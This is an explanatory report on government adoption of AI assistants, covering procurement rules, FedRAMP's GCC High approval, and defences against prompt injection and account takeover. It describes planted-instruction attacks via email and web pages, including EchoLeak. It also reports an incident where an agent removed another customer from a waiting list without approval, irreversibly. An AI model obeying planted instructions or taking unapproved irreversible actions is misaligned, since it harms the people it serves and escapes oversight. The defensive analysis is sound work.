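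The overlay for assistants would be the most useful one here, but NIST began with predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline of the predictive overlay from January 2026. NIST (2026) plans to fold that outline into two later reports. In 2025, NIST had aimed to publish its first full draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. NIST also said that organisations could use as many or as few of its suggestions as they liked, so even a finished overlay would bind an agency or vendor only if a programme like FedRAMP adopted it. That would be fairly easy, because FedRAMP's Rev5 controls come from the same catalogue.

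Congress has taken a more compulsory approach to defence contractors. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the department's AI. The department must weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the requirements will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI systems the act covers. A company that hosts an assistant for the Pentagon could well be covered.

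The act sets no date for compliance, but it required a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that CMMC began with a similar provision in the act for fiscal year 2020 and took years to finalise. Freshfields, another law firm, expects the new framework to follow the same pattern. It also notes that throughout 2025 the Justice Department reached settlements with companies that had accepted cyber security terms without meeting them. These settlements give a future AI framework some force, but until the Defense Department writes the requirements, it is unclear whether they will cover prompt injection or only the protection of servers and models.

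GSA moved faster by putting terms into contracts. Its AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts if they chose. The clause covers AI that the government buys, expressly including document and productivity tools, so it applies to office assistants. It generally does not cover a contractor's internal AI.

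The clause protects "government usage context", meaning information that exists because the government used an AI system and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about non-public activities. The inference may come from several pieces of information together, so a vendor must protect a revealing combination even when every fact in it is unclassified. An official's daily questions about the same sanctions list would seem to qualify. This makes the mosaic theory a contract term. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed much the same test in July, including the case where no single record reveals the conclusion.

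Hosting, support and security companies may see only the government data their work requires. The prime contractor, which deals directly with the government, must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the data. It need not pass on the foreign-control requirements for open-source models whose code and training data are public as well as their weights, but this exemption does not cover models with only public weights. These terms restrict what vendors do with data, but they do not stop a spy who has taken over an official's account from reading the official's questions.

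The clause also requires the contractor to report, within seven calendar days, any material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful, among other things. This is quicker than FedRAMP's 10 business days, and it covers changes in how the model behaves as well as in where data goes. But a vendor could reasonably argue that a model which falls for more planted emails has the same guardrails as before. The government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend use of the model at any time. An agency could choose prompt injection as one of those other factors. Most of the public argument over the clause has been about a different factor, "unsolicited ideological content".

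The table compares the regimes that already apply.

| Regime | Encryption, staffing, access and logging | Prompt injection | What retrieval can reach | Agents' actions | Model changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Yes, at the vendor | Not by name | No, the agency sets permissions | Not by name | Notice, usually after a new model arrives |
| Impact levels | Yes, with stricter staffing and separation | Not by name | No, the command sets permissions | Not by name | Largely follows FedRAMP |
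| CMMC Level 2 | Yes, at the contractor | No | Partly, through limits on who can open CUI | No | No rule specific to AI |
| IRAP (Australia) | Yes | Yes, for makers of language-model software | Left to the agency | Yes, for makers of language-model software | Left to the agency |
| UK principles | Yes, largely on the supplier's account | Left to the department | Left to the department | Left to the department | Left to the department |
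| SecNumCloud (France) | Yes, plus ownership | No | No | No | No rule specific to AI |
| GSA clause | Mainly access to data | Not by name, but the government may test | No | Not by name | Notice within seven days if guardrails or performance get materially worse |

An American agency could fill some of these gaps before it signs an authority to operate. It could search its own tenant from an ordinary account and use the GSA clause to test the model with planted instructions. FedRAMP's limit on extra requirements should not prevent either test, because the agency would do the work and the vendor would have nothing new to certify. Neither FedRAMP's rules nor the GSA clause requires an agency to run these tests, and an agency that does has no duty to share the results with the next agency to buy the same assistant.

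## How the accreditation of government clouds has held up

FedRAMP can protect agencies only if vendors give its reviewers the information they ask for, and if the programme refuses approval when they do not. In March 2026 ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, reported that Microsoft had not given reviewers the information they asked for about its GCC High cloud, and that FedRAMP had approved the service anyway. The report draws on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Microsoft disputes much of the account but accepts that it disagreed with FedRAMP for years.

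### Five years of review

The Justice Department sponsored GCC High for FedRAMP. After an outside assessor examined the service and the department did its own evaluation, Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, authorised it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's rules let other agencies adopt the product while the programme was still reviewing it.

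The application reached FedRAMP in April 2020, when the programme was starting to review new applications more closely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, had recently called for better oversight in its audit *Cloud Computing Security* (2019). According to ProPublica, the GAO had found that agencies' own reviews were sometimes poor.

The reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show each step that data takes between servers and where the vendor encrypts it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit so that someone who intercepts the data cannot read it. Microsoft said that diagramming every service in GCC High would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the mail service. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where it encrypted and decrypted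 the data. The reviewers supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams never had enough detail. Former members of the team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams.

John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, blamed the programme for never setting a standard for the drawings. People who had worked on Microsoft's cloud instead blamed the decades-old code it was partly built on, which the company's own engineers struggled to map. Both explanations may be right, but either way the reviewers could not check the encryption.

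In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft it would have to start again. The theft of officials' email that summer had prompted a call from the White House, which Conrad took as support for standing firm. One reviewer told the Justice Department that whenever the team managed to see inside a hidden part of the system, it found a problem.

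Microsoft and the Justice Department pushed back together at a meeting that December. Bergin said FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the assessor, and Rogers supported him. The department could not easily stop using GCC High, and it thought the cloud was better than the old government data centres. Meanwhile, GCC High had spread to other agencies and to contractors such as Boeing. Some contractors feared they were breaking Pentagon rules that require their cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards.

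A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and examined Microsoft's evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found basic problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how promptly it fixed them, and wrote that it had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It still favoured approval with conditions, because refusal would affect the agencies that already used GCC High. FedRAMP authorised the service on 26 December 2024. A cover report described the service's deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and told agencies to review the package carefully and take questions to Microsoft.

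FedRAMP had reasonable grounds for this decision. Agencies could not have moved their mail quickly, and the conditions gave the programme some continuing hold over Microsoft. But FedRAMP had itself allowed the product to spread during the review, and then gave that spread as the main reason for approving it.

### The replies, and what the investigation did not show

Microsoft replied on the day ProPublica published. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the vice president responsible for Office 365, called the reporting "flawed" and wrote that GCC High had passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". According to Lorimer, dated plans covered the remaining problems under continuing oversight, as is normal, and agencies' chief information officers can obtain the whole package through FedRAMP. He did not mention the diagrams or the reviewers' written lack of confidence. A Microsoft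 spokesperson told ProPublica that FedRAMP had never passed that finding on to the company, and that Microsoft had since met the conditions. Bergin called the finding "pretty damning" when ProPublica read it to him.

GSA, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP had strengthened its oversight since 2020, and that the programme's job was to give agencies enough information to make their own decisions, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. Under a 2024 White House memorandum, FedRAMP was expected to do more, including analysing and validating vendors' claims. Even by GSA's narrower account of the programme's job, the approval of GCC High is hard to defend, because the reviewers had written that the gaps would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions".

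The Justice Department declined to comment. Microsoft, which hired Rogers in 2025, said that she stood by her evaluation and that her hiring was unrelated to it.

ProPublica did not report any breach caused by the approval. The reviewers could not tell whether Microsoft encrypted the data at every step, but they did not find that it failed to. Their findings on scanning and repairs are more direct evidence of weakness, but they concern two services, and ProPublica does not say how slow the repairs were. Better diagrams would probably not have prevented the 2023 mail theft, because the hackers used forged sign-in tokens.

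### Engineers in China

The approvals had also missed who was maintaining the clouds. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department systems that hold data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The department requires people who handle such data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft got around this rule by using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands for them.

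The escorts often lacked the skill to judge what they were entering. A team of about 50 at Insight Global, a staffing company, handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. The company advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour, and the main requirement was a Secret clearance. One escort told ProPublica that the team trusted the engineers, but added, "we really can't tell".

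Microsoft said that the engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that its staff reviewed requests. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, accepted that an escort would not recognise a disguised malicious command, though he thought the harm such a command could do was limited. Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, and an engineer in China would find it hard to refuse a request from the security services. Harry Coker, a former senior executive at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said his old colleagues would have loved such access. Nobody has published evidence that an engineer misused the access.

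The Pentagon had at least two chances to discover the arrangement. A former Insight Global contractor complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024, but that August the inspector general of DISA, which grades clouds for the department, closed the case and referred it to management. Six months later, DISA accepted a 125-page security plan from Microsoft, which ProPublica later obtained. Under the plan, screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel", but it does not mention foreign engineers or China. Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the arrangement. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, called the episode a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". An assessor could have confirmed that everyone with direct access had passed the checks without learning who was writing the commands.

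ProPublica found that Microsoft also used escorts in GCC, where parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce Departments keep data. Microsoft used them in GCC High as well. Amazon and Oracle said they did not use support staff in China for federal customers, and Google said it had no escort programme.

The response was fast by government standards:

- In July 2025, within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds. It said it was taking similar steps for GCC.
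- In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust", an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security. ProPublica noted that such a letter is milder than the formal notice that can precede the end of a contract.
- In September the department barred cloud staff from adversarial countries. It also required escorts to be technically qualified, and logs to record each escorted person's country and commands, ProPublica reported.
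- In December Congress put the ban into law for people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, covering indirect as well as direct access. The law also requires briefings to Congress, with the first due by June 2026, according to ProPublica.

Engineers in other foreign countries may still work under escort. The new logs should help investigators review incidents afterward, but an escort will still have to recognise a harmful command at the time. As of July 2026, the Pentagon would not tell ProPublica whether its investigation had found anything.

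### Assessors whom vendors pay

Cloud vendors choose and pay the outside firms that assess their services for FedRAMP and the Defense Department. A former GSA official compared this to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos, Microsoft's assessor, said, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos "vehemently" denied this and said that an independent nonprofit body audits it for impartiality and competence.

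The GCC High review provides more specific evidence. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 two assessors, Coalfire and then its replacement Kratos, privately admitted that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence whatever they would not put in an official report, which it would have had little need to do if vendors' money had no influence on the reports. The account of what the firms said rests on one unnamed reviewer. Kratos says it would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft supplied every diagram the rules required. Coalfire did not respond to questions.

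GSA argues that payment creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards, and that an assessor with doubts should record them as a formal finding. FedRAMP can also discipline assessors. It put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to losing accreditation, because it thought the firm should have pushed Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some assessors more training. Bergin, by contrast, argued that if FedRAMP decides who may be an assessor, it should accept the assessor's answers.

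Cost is another argument for having vendors hire their own assessors, since FedRAMP's annual budget of about $10 million could not cover detailed assessments of hundreds of services. But vendors could still pay if the government chose the assessors, which would remove much of the pressure on assessors to please the vendors.

A vendor's staff can mislead even an independent assessor. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors and telling others to do the same during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government.

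### What agencies check after approval

FedRAMP responded to its doubts about GCC High by asking agencies to review it themselves. GAO's audits suggest that many agencies do not do such reviews well.

| GAO audit | What auditors examined | Result | Recommendations still open in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Six security practices at four agencies | No agency fully followed all six | 9 of 35 |
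| September 2024 | Cloud-buying guidance at 24 agencies | 11 did not require clear performance measures, and 17 did not require plans to fix non-compliance | 12 of 17 |
| June 2026 | Three security practices on eight cloud systems at four agencies | Agencies fully followed all three on three systems | 12 new ones, issued in June |

All the systems in the 2023 audit ran on FedRAMP-approved clouds, but some agencies had not documented their own authorisation or held the vendor to FedRAMP's requirements, according to FedScoop. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that the use of FedRAMP grew by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. But several agencies admitted using unapproved services, which GAO attributed partly to a lack of oversight, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*.

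The latest audit, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), covered the State Department, the Department of Transportation, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. Transportation did everything GAO looked for on both its systems. State collected and reviewed audit logs for both its systems but could not show that it had read one vendor's security reports. Veterans Affairs could not show that it collected or reviewed audit logs for either system, although its own rules require it to collect them. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations and said it was moving to a new monitoring system.

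GAO withheld the names of the eight systems for security reasons, so Microsoft 365 may not be among them, and four agencies cannot represent the whole government. The finding about Veterans Affairs is still worrying because its inspectors had already found oversharing there. If the department's Microsoft logs also go unread, nobody there would notice an intruder using an assistant to collect overshared files. The same weakness recurs across agencies. In March 2026 the council of federal inspectors general, drawing on 35 reports from 2014 to 2024, listed continuous monitoring and vendor oversight among the practices agencies need.

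FedRAMP has less capacity to make up for this than it had during the GCC High review. The Trump administration cut its staff to roughly two dozen and its budget to the lowest in a decade, while FedRAMP approved products at a record pace. People who have worked there told ProPublica that it now does little more than rubber-stamp products, which GSA disputes. It does enforce simple rules, such as the requirement that vendors answer security emails. In a July 2026 test, 652 services responded and 10 failed, and FedRAMP gave the vendors that failed until 4 August to submit a plan or risk losing their approval (FedRAMP, 2026).

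Most public audits of cloud approvals are American. The European Union began work on its own certification scheme in 2020 but had not adopted it by September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud, with general availability from October*), so there is no EU-wide approval to audit. Each British department and Australian agency decides for itself whether to accept a cloud service's risks, so auditors there have no single decision to examine like the one on GCC High.

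### Copilot inside GCC High

Microsoft brought Copilot to GCC High in December 2025, almost a year after FedRAMP approved the cloud, so the 2024 reviewers did not examine Copilot as GCC High customers now use it. They examined mail and Teams, two of the places Copilot searches, and found problems with both the evidence and the upkeep. They did not reach SharePoint and OneDrive, where Copilot finds files. Copilot also adds routes for data to the language model and back to the mailbox, and agencies can't assume that the 2024 approval covered how Microsoft protects them.

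This does not show that Copilot is unsafe. Microsoft may have had it assessed separately before launch, and agencies can ask to see that work. Missing encryption would mainly help an intruder or a dishonest employee inside Microsoft's network. A spy signed in as an official sees decrypted mail and files either way.

Going by the published dates, Copilot overlapped with the risk from escorted engineers in only one of the three government clouds, GCC. Copilot reached GCC in December 2024, about seven months before Microsoft said it was changing its support there. It reached GCC High and the DoD cloud after Microsoft had stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon. No published report says that any of these engineers worked on Copilot.

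*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), a ProPublica essay, compares the government's discounted AI deals with the free security upgrades Microsoft offered it in 2021. Cheap licences could put assistants in the position GCC High was in by 2024. If Copilot is free for a year and thousands of officials come to rely on it, a reviewer who later finds a serious fault will have to weigh that fault against the disruption of switching Copilot off.

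## Official advice, restrictions and safeguards

FedRAMP leaves each agency to decide how to set up an assistant and which staff may use it. Cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain and allied countries advise on those choices, and several parliaments and governments have blocked particular products. The cyber agencies also see secret reporting, so their caution may reflect unpublished attacks, but outsiders can judge only the reasons given publicly.

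### What the cyber agencies advise

The clearest official view of prompt injection is David C's warning, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that it may never be fully cured. He bases this on how language models work, not on an incident or experiment. Developers can train a model to favour its owner's instructions, or mark which text is data, but the model itself does not enforce either distinction. His argument would not apply to a new kind of model that did. Tests so far fit his view, since newer models usually obey planted instructions less often but persistent attackers still get through.

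David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he thinks language models are "inherently confusable". He suggests that if an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults, and he sees a risk of a similar wave of breaches as organisations build language models into most of their software.

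The broadest advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. They also suggest considering simpler solutions first, such as dropping a low-value process.

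The agencies illustrate this advice with five invented scenarios. In one, an organisation gives an agent wide access to its finances, mail and contracts. An intruder who takes over a minor tool then uses that access to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies admit that tests of agents may give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Their advice is therefore a precaution about a technology they can't yet measure well, and weak evidence that anyone is attacking agents.

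Not all of the governments involved follow the advice closely. The National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, is part of the US Defense Department, whose staff had already created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. Many may be little more than saved instructions, but the portal holds controlled unclassified information, which is hard to call non-sensitive. The guidance mainly concerns systems that run without continuous human involvement, so it leaves open how to handle an assistant that only answers questions, even though that assistant may read the same mail.

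In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice after a reported incident. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user had not approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it. The incident did not involve espionage, but it shows that agents can do unexpected harm without an attacker.

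The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also urged organisations that month to run agents in isolated environments, supervise them and restrict their access, according to Mascellino (2026) in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In October NIST, CISA and the NSA detailed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, reporting and recovering from incidents involving rogue agents, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

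### Bans and reversals

In March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot and blocked it on all House Windows devices. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quotes the stated reason, a risk of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". The ban applied to the commercial version, and the House's chief administrative officer promised to assess the government version once it was available. In June 2023 the House had similarly allowed limited use of the paid version of ChatGPT and banned the free one.

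Eighteen months after the ban, the House started giving Copilot to members and staff. FedScoop describes the rollout as a one-year pilot and reports that a review, which lasted more than two years, was already under way when the ban began. Between the ban and the rollout, the Committee on House Administration (2024) approved an AI policy that defined permissible uses, and Microsoft launched Copilot in GCC. According to Axios, the House's version would have "heightened legal and data protections". These changes partly answer the objection about unapproved clouds but do little about planted instructions or oversharing, which the House had not given as reasons for the ban.

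The European Parliament switched off built-in AI features on work devices in February 2026 after its technical staff could not guarantee the safety of functions such as writing assistants, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears* quotes an internal email explaining that some features were "sending data off the device" for tasks the device could do itself. Support staff were still working out how much data the suppliers received. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* describes the measure as temporary, and Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns* reports that it left third-party apps mostly unaffected.

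Sweden's Government Offices, which support the prime minister and the ministries, blocked ChatGPT and Claude on work computers on 26 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). The official in charge of digitalisation said that using AI from companies with no formal agreement with the office could harm information security, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). Staff may still use Copilot, and some can reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform, Intric. The office strengthened Copilot's protections after an internal review but would not describe the changes for security reasons. Sweden's tax agency has imposed similar blocks.

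Bans on the chatbot and models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are more directly linked to espionage. Norway's parliament banned the chatbot in February 2025 from every device with access to its systems, after the national security authority warned about data protection. Denmark's parliament advised members and staff to uninstall it, according to the OECD's *Norwegian parliament bans Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025).

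The US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek on 26 June 2026, though the order became public only in October. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave two reasons: DeepSeek stores data in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain it, and what users type could produce "actionable intelligence" alone or, as in the mosaic theory, in combination with public data.

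Mullin's argument about data storage is strongest for the service that DeepSeek runs itself, because an agency running a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers would not need to send its questions to China. The order also covers downloaded copies and other companies' applications built on DeepSeek, according to Kitson (2026), *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*. Mullin also cited the potential for malware, which could justify the wider ban. An agency that wants an exception must ask 60 days in advance and show a compelling reason, such as a critical function it could not otherwise perform.

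The House, the European Parliament, Sweden and the governments that banned DeepSeek worried mainly about data reaching a supplier they had not approved or did not trust. None of these bans would stop a spy who took over an official's account from querying the approved assistant.

### Whether to wait

Some people would keep AI assistants off sensitive networks until the assistants can resist planted instructions. Much of the reasoning comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025) argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough. The standard method for preventing SQL injection gives full protection when programmers follow it, and he thinks databases would be unsafe if it worked only 99% of the time. A filter that stopped 99% of planted emails would let through about 20 of every 2,000, and a foreign intelligence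 service has the resources to send 2,000.

A department that waits to adopt an assistant loses only some staff time, but adopting too early may expose a negotiating position that it cannot make secret again. The department may also find the assistant hard to remove, as agencies did with GCC High. If the six agencies are right about the state of testing, it also cannot easily test whether its assistant is safe enough.

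If David C is right, the condition after "until" may never be met, and a temporary delay would become a permanent ban. Supporters could instead set a condition that departments can meet, such as strict limits on what a misled assistant can reach. Making assistants harder to mislead would also not stop an attacker who uses a stolen account.

Others argue that officials will use AI whatever the rules say, so they should have a tool that departments can supervise. More than a million people tried GenAI.mil in its first two months, which suggests strong demand. Under a ban, some of these people might paste official documents into a public chatbot on a personal phone, where the department has no log, no sign-in rules and no contract with the supplier. Even the acting head of CISA reportedly put government documents into public ChatGPT. Microsoft, which sells such a tool, also favours adoption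 with safeguards. *Microsoft recommends data controls for government AI adoption* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company advises governments to control their data and test whole systems.

The argument that approved tools reduce secret use would be stronger with figures on the size of the drop, but press accounts of the House and Swedish decisions give none. One break-in to an approved assistant that searches an official's mail may also expose far more than the official would ever have pasted into a chatbot.

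Staff who paste a document into a chatbot already have the document and want help with it. An approved chatbot that works only from uploaded documents, as GenAI.mil largely does, meets that need without access to their mailboxes. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Secret chatbot use is a good reason to provide an approved chatbot, but a weaker reason to connect it to everyone's mail and files. The case for connecting it has to depend mainly on the time it saves.

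### Permissions and labels

A department that connects an assistant can choose among several safeguards, which do not all protect against the same kind of attack.

| Safeguard | If an outsider plants an instruction | If a spy takes over an account |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming permissions | Less for a misled assistant to find | Less for the thief to open |
| Sensitivity labels | Can keep labelled files out of answers | Little help if the thief can open the files directly |
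| Web search off | Blocks planted web pages but not email | Little help |
| Limits on connectors and agents | Fewer ways to leak or change data | Fewer systems within reach |
| Logging | Helps to detect attempts | Helps to detect and reconstruct the theft |
| Isolated classified copies | Keep out strangers' email and live web pages | The spy needs access to the classified network |
| Participant-aware access control | Stops answers from revealing files to readers without access | No help |

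Trimming permissions, or removing staff access to files they do not need, is the most dependable safeguard. An assistant that respects permissions cannot retrieve a file its user may not open, even if an attacker misleads it. The inspectors' findings at Veterans Affairs and the IRS suggest that staff in large departments can open many files they do not need.

The six agencies apply the same principle to agents. Their examples of excessive access are a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only its user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They recommend giving each agent its own identity, only the access its task requires, and credentials that expire when the job is done. Departments also need to recheck each agent's access, because agents tend to gain more over time.

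Trimming staff access to files is slow. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data. CoreView sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from that fear. Trimming access also makes the assistant less useful, since it will miss some documents that would have improved an answer. Staff will also have to ask for files they used to open freely.

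Sensitivity labels let a department keep a confidential file out of answers while the people who need it keep their access. They worked in the Project Bunny test, where Copilot refused to reveal a labelled email, but a coding error in early 2026 let it summarise confidential mail despite customers' rules. Labels also fail when staff choose the wrong one, as happened on the IRS sites that held tax data. Encryption that denies a user the right to extract text is stronger than a label alone. These protections also stop the assistant from helping with the papers officials may most want summarised, and staff who label too much will make it useless for ordinary work as well.

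### Web search, connectors and agents

Turning off web search keeps queries inside the office and keeps outside web pages out of answers, but makes the answers somewhat worse. The six agencies name web search as a route for planted instructions, but attackers can also use email, as EchoLeak showed. A department could instead use one tool that searches the web but cannot open internal files, and another that opens internal files but cannot search the web. The agencies recommend separating agents by function in this way. Staff would then have to move information between the tools manually.

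Limits on connectors and agents reduce the harm a misled assistant can do. David C prefers fixed limits in ordinary software to filters that look for suspicious text, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant would therefore lose access to internal tools while reading a stranger's email. This would block many attacks, but it would also stop the assistant from using the department's files to answer questions from the public, which an office might buy it to do.

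The agencies also advise organisations to let agents use only approved tools and to check permissions at each action, since an approval given at start-up may be out of date. They say people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Microsoft announced Copilot for GCC High in December 2025 but held back connectors and the Researcher and Analyst agents for a second wave in 2026.

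Human approval is a weaker check on leaks than on actions. An official can easily see that an agent is about to delete a folder, but Bhatt and colleagues found that a draft reply can reveal confidential information even when the official reads it before sending. An agent that stops for approval at every step also saves little time.

### Logging

Logs can reveal a theft, though they do not stop it. The State Department found the 2023 mail theft because it had the right log and a rule to monitor it. David C advises recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every use of another system. Attackers will probably need several attempts to refine a planted instruction, so failed requests to other systems may give an early warning.

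The six agencies warn that agents make logs harder to read, because their long chains of steps produce large, repetitive records and an intruder acting through a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate. They recommend preventing agents from writing to logs and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. Analysts must also find time to read the entries, and GAO saw no evidence that analysts at Veterans Affairs were reading them.

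A full log is a second copy of what officials asked and what the assistant answered, so an intruder might want it as much as the mailbox. A department that keeps logs longer than Microsoft's default of 180 days can investigate older break-ins, but an intruder could also steal more records. The department can reduce this risk by storing the log separately and giving only a few investigators access.

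### Isolated classified copies

A government can also run a commercial model inside a classified network, as the Pentagon does. Strangers cannot email an assistant there, it does not search the live web, and the supplier need not receive users' questions. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies show that officials consider this workable. However, published security tests have focused on commercial products and simulated offices, so the evidence that this arrangement is safe rests mostly on how hard the network is to reach.

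Isolation does not remove every risk. Intelligence agencies collect foreign governments' documents, and one could contain a planted instruction. If the network's permissions are too wide, a cleared insider could use the assistant to find secrets outside their work. An answer that combines several Secret files could deserve a higher classification than any of them. Updates are harder to deliver to an isolated network, so its users may have older models. Above all, most officials do most of their work on unclassified networks, where an isolated copy offers no protection.

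### Access rules for everyone who will see an answer

Bhatt and colleagues' rule, which they call participant-aware access control, lets an assistant use a passage only if everyone in the exchange has permission to read it. Adding a person to the exchange can therefore reduce the material the assistant may use but never expand it.

For an email reply, the assistant would check the permissions of the official and every recipient, including those copied in, before it gave the model any file. For a shared document, it would check the permissions of everyone who can read it. If some recipients lacked access to a file, an assistant that drafts for review would ask the official for explicit consent to use it, while one that sends mail by itself would leave it out.

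In the earlier example of an invented trade ministry, the official could open 8,020 files after the clean-up. The assistant could use about 6,000 of them, mainly guidance and templates, in a reply to someone in the other directorate. It could use none in a reply to a foreign diplomat unless the ministry had shared some with that diplomat, so the official would have to approve each file or write the reply without the assistant. This is a serious drawback for a foreign ministry, where many important letters go to outsiders.

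The evidence for the rule is mainly logical. If the permissions are correct and the software checks them every time, a recipient cannot learn anything from a retrieved file they are not allowed to open, however cleverly they word their email. But Bhatt and colleagues only propose the rule for retrieval, so its effect on everyday office work is untested.

The rule also depends on who counts as involved. In an attack like EchoLeak, the employee both asks the question and is the only intended reader of the answer, so checking those two roles would reveal nothing wrong. The assistant would also have to count the people who wrote the passages it retrieves, which would make the rule similar to Willison and Bista's and just as restrictive. The check also cannot correct oversharing, because it relies on existing permissions.
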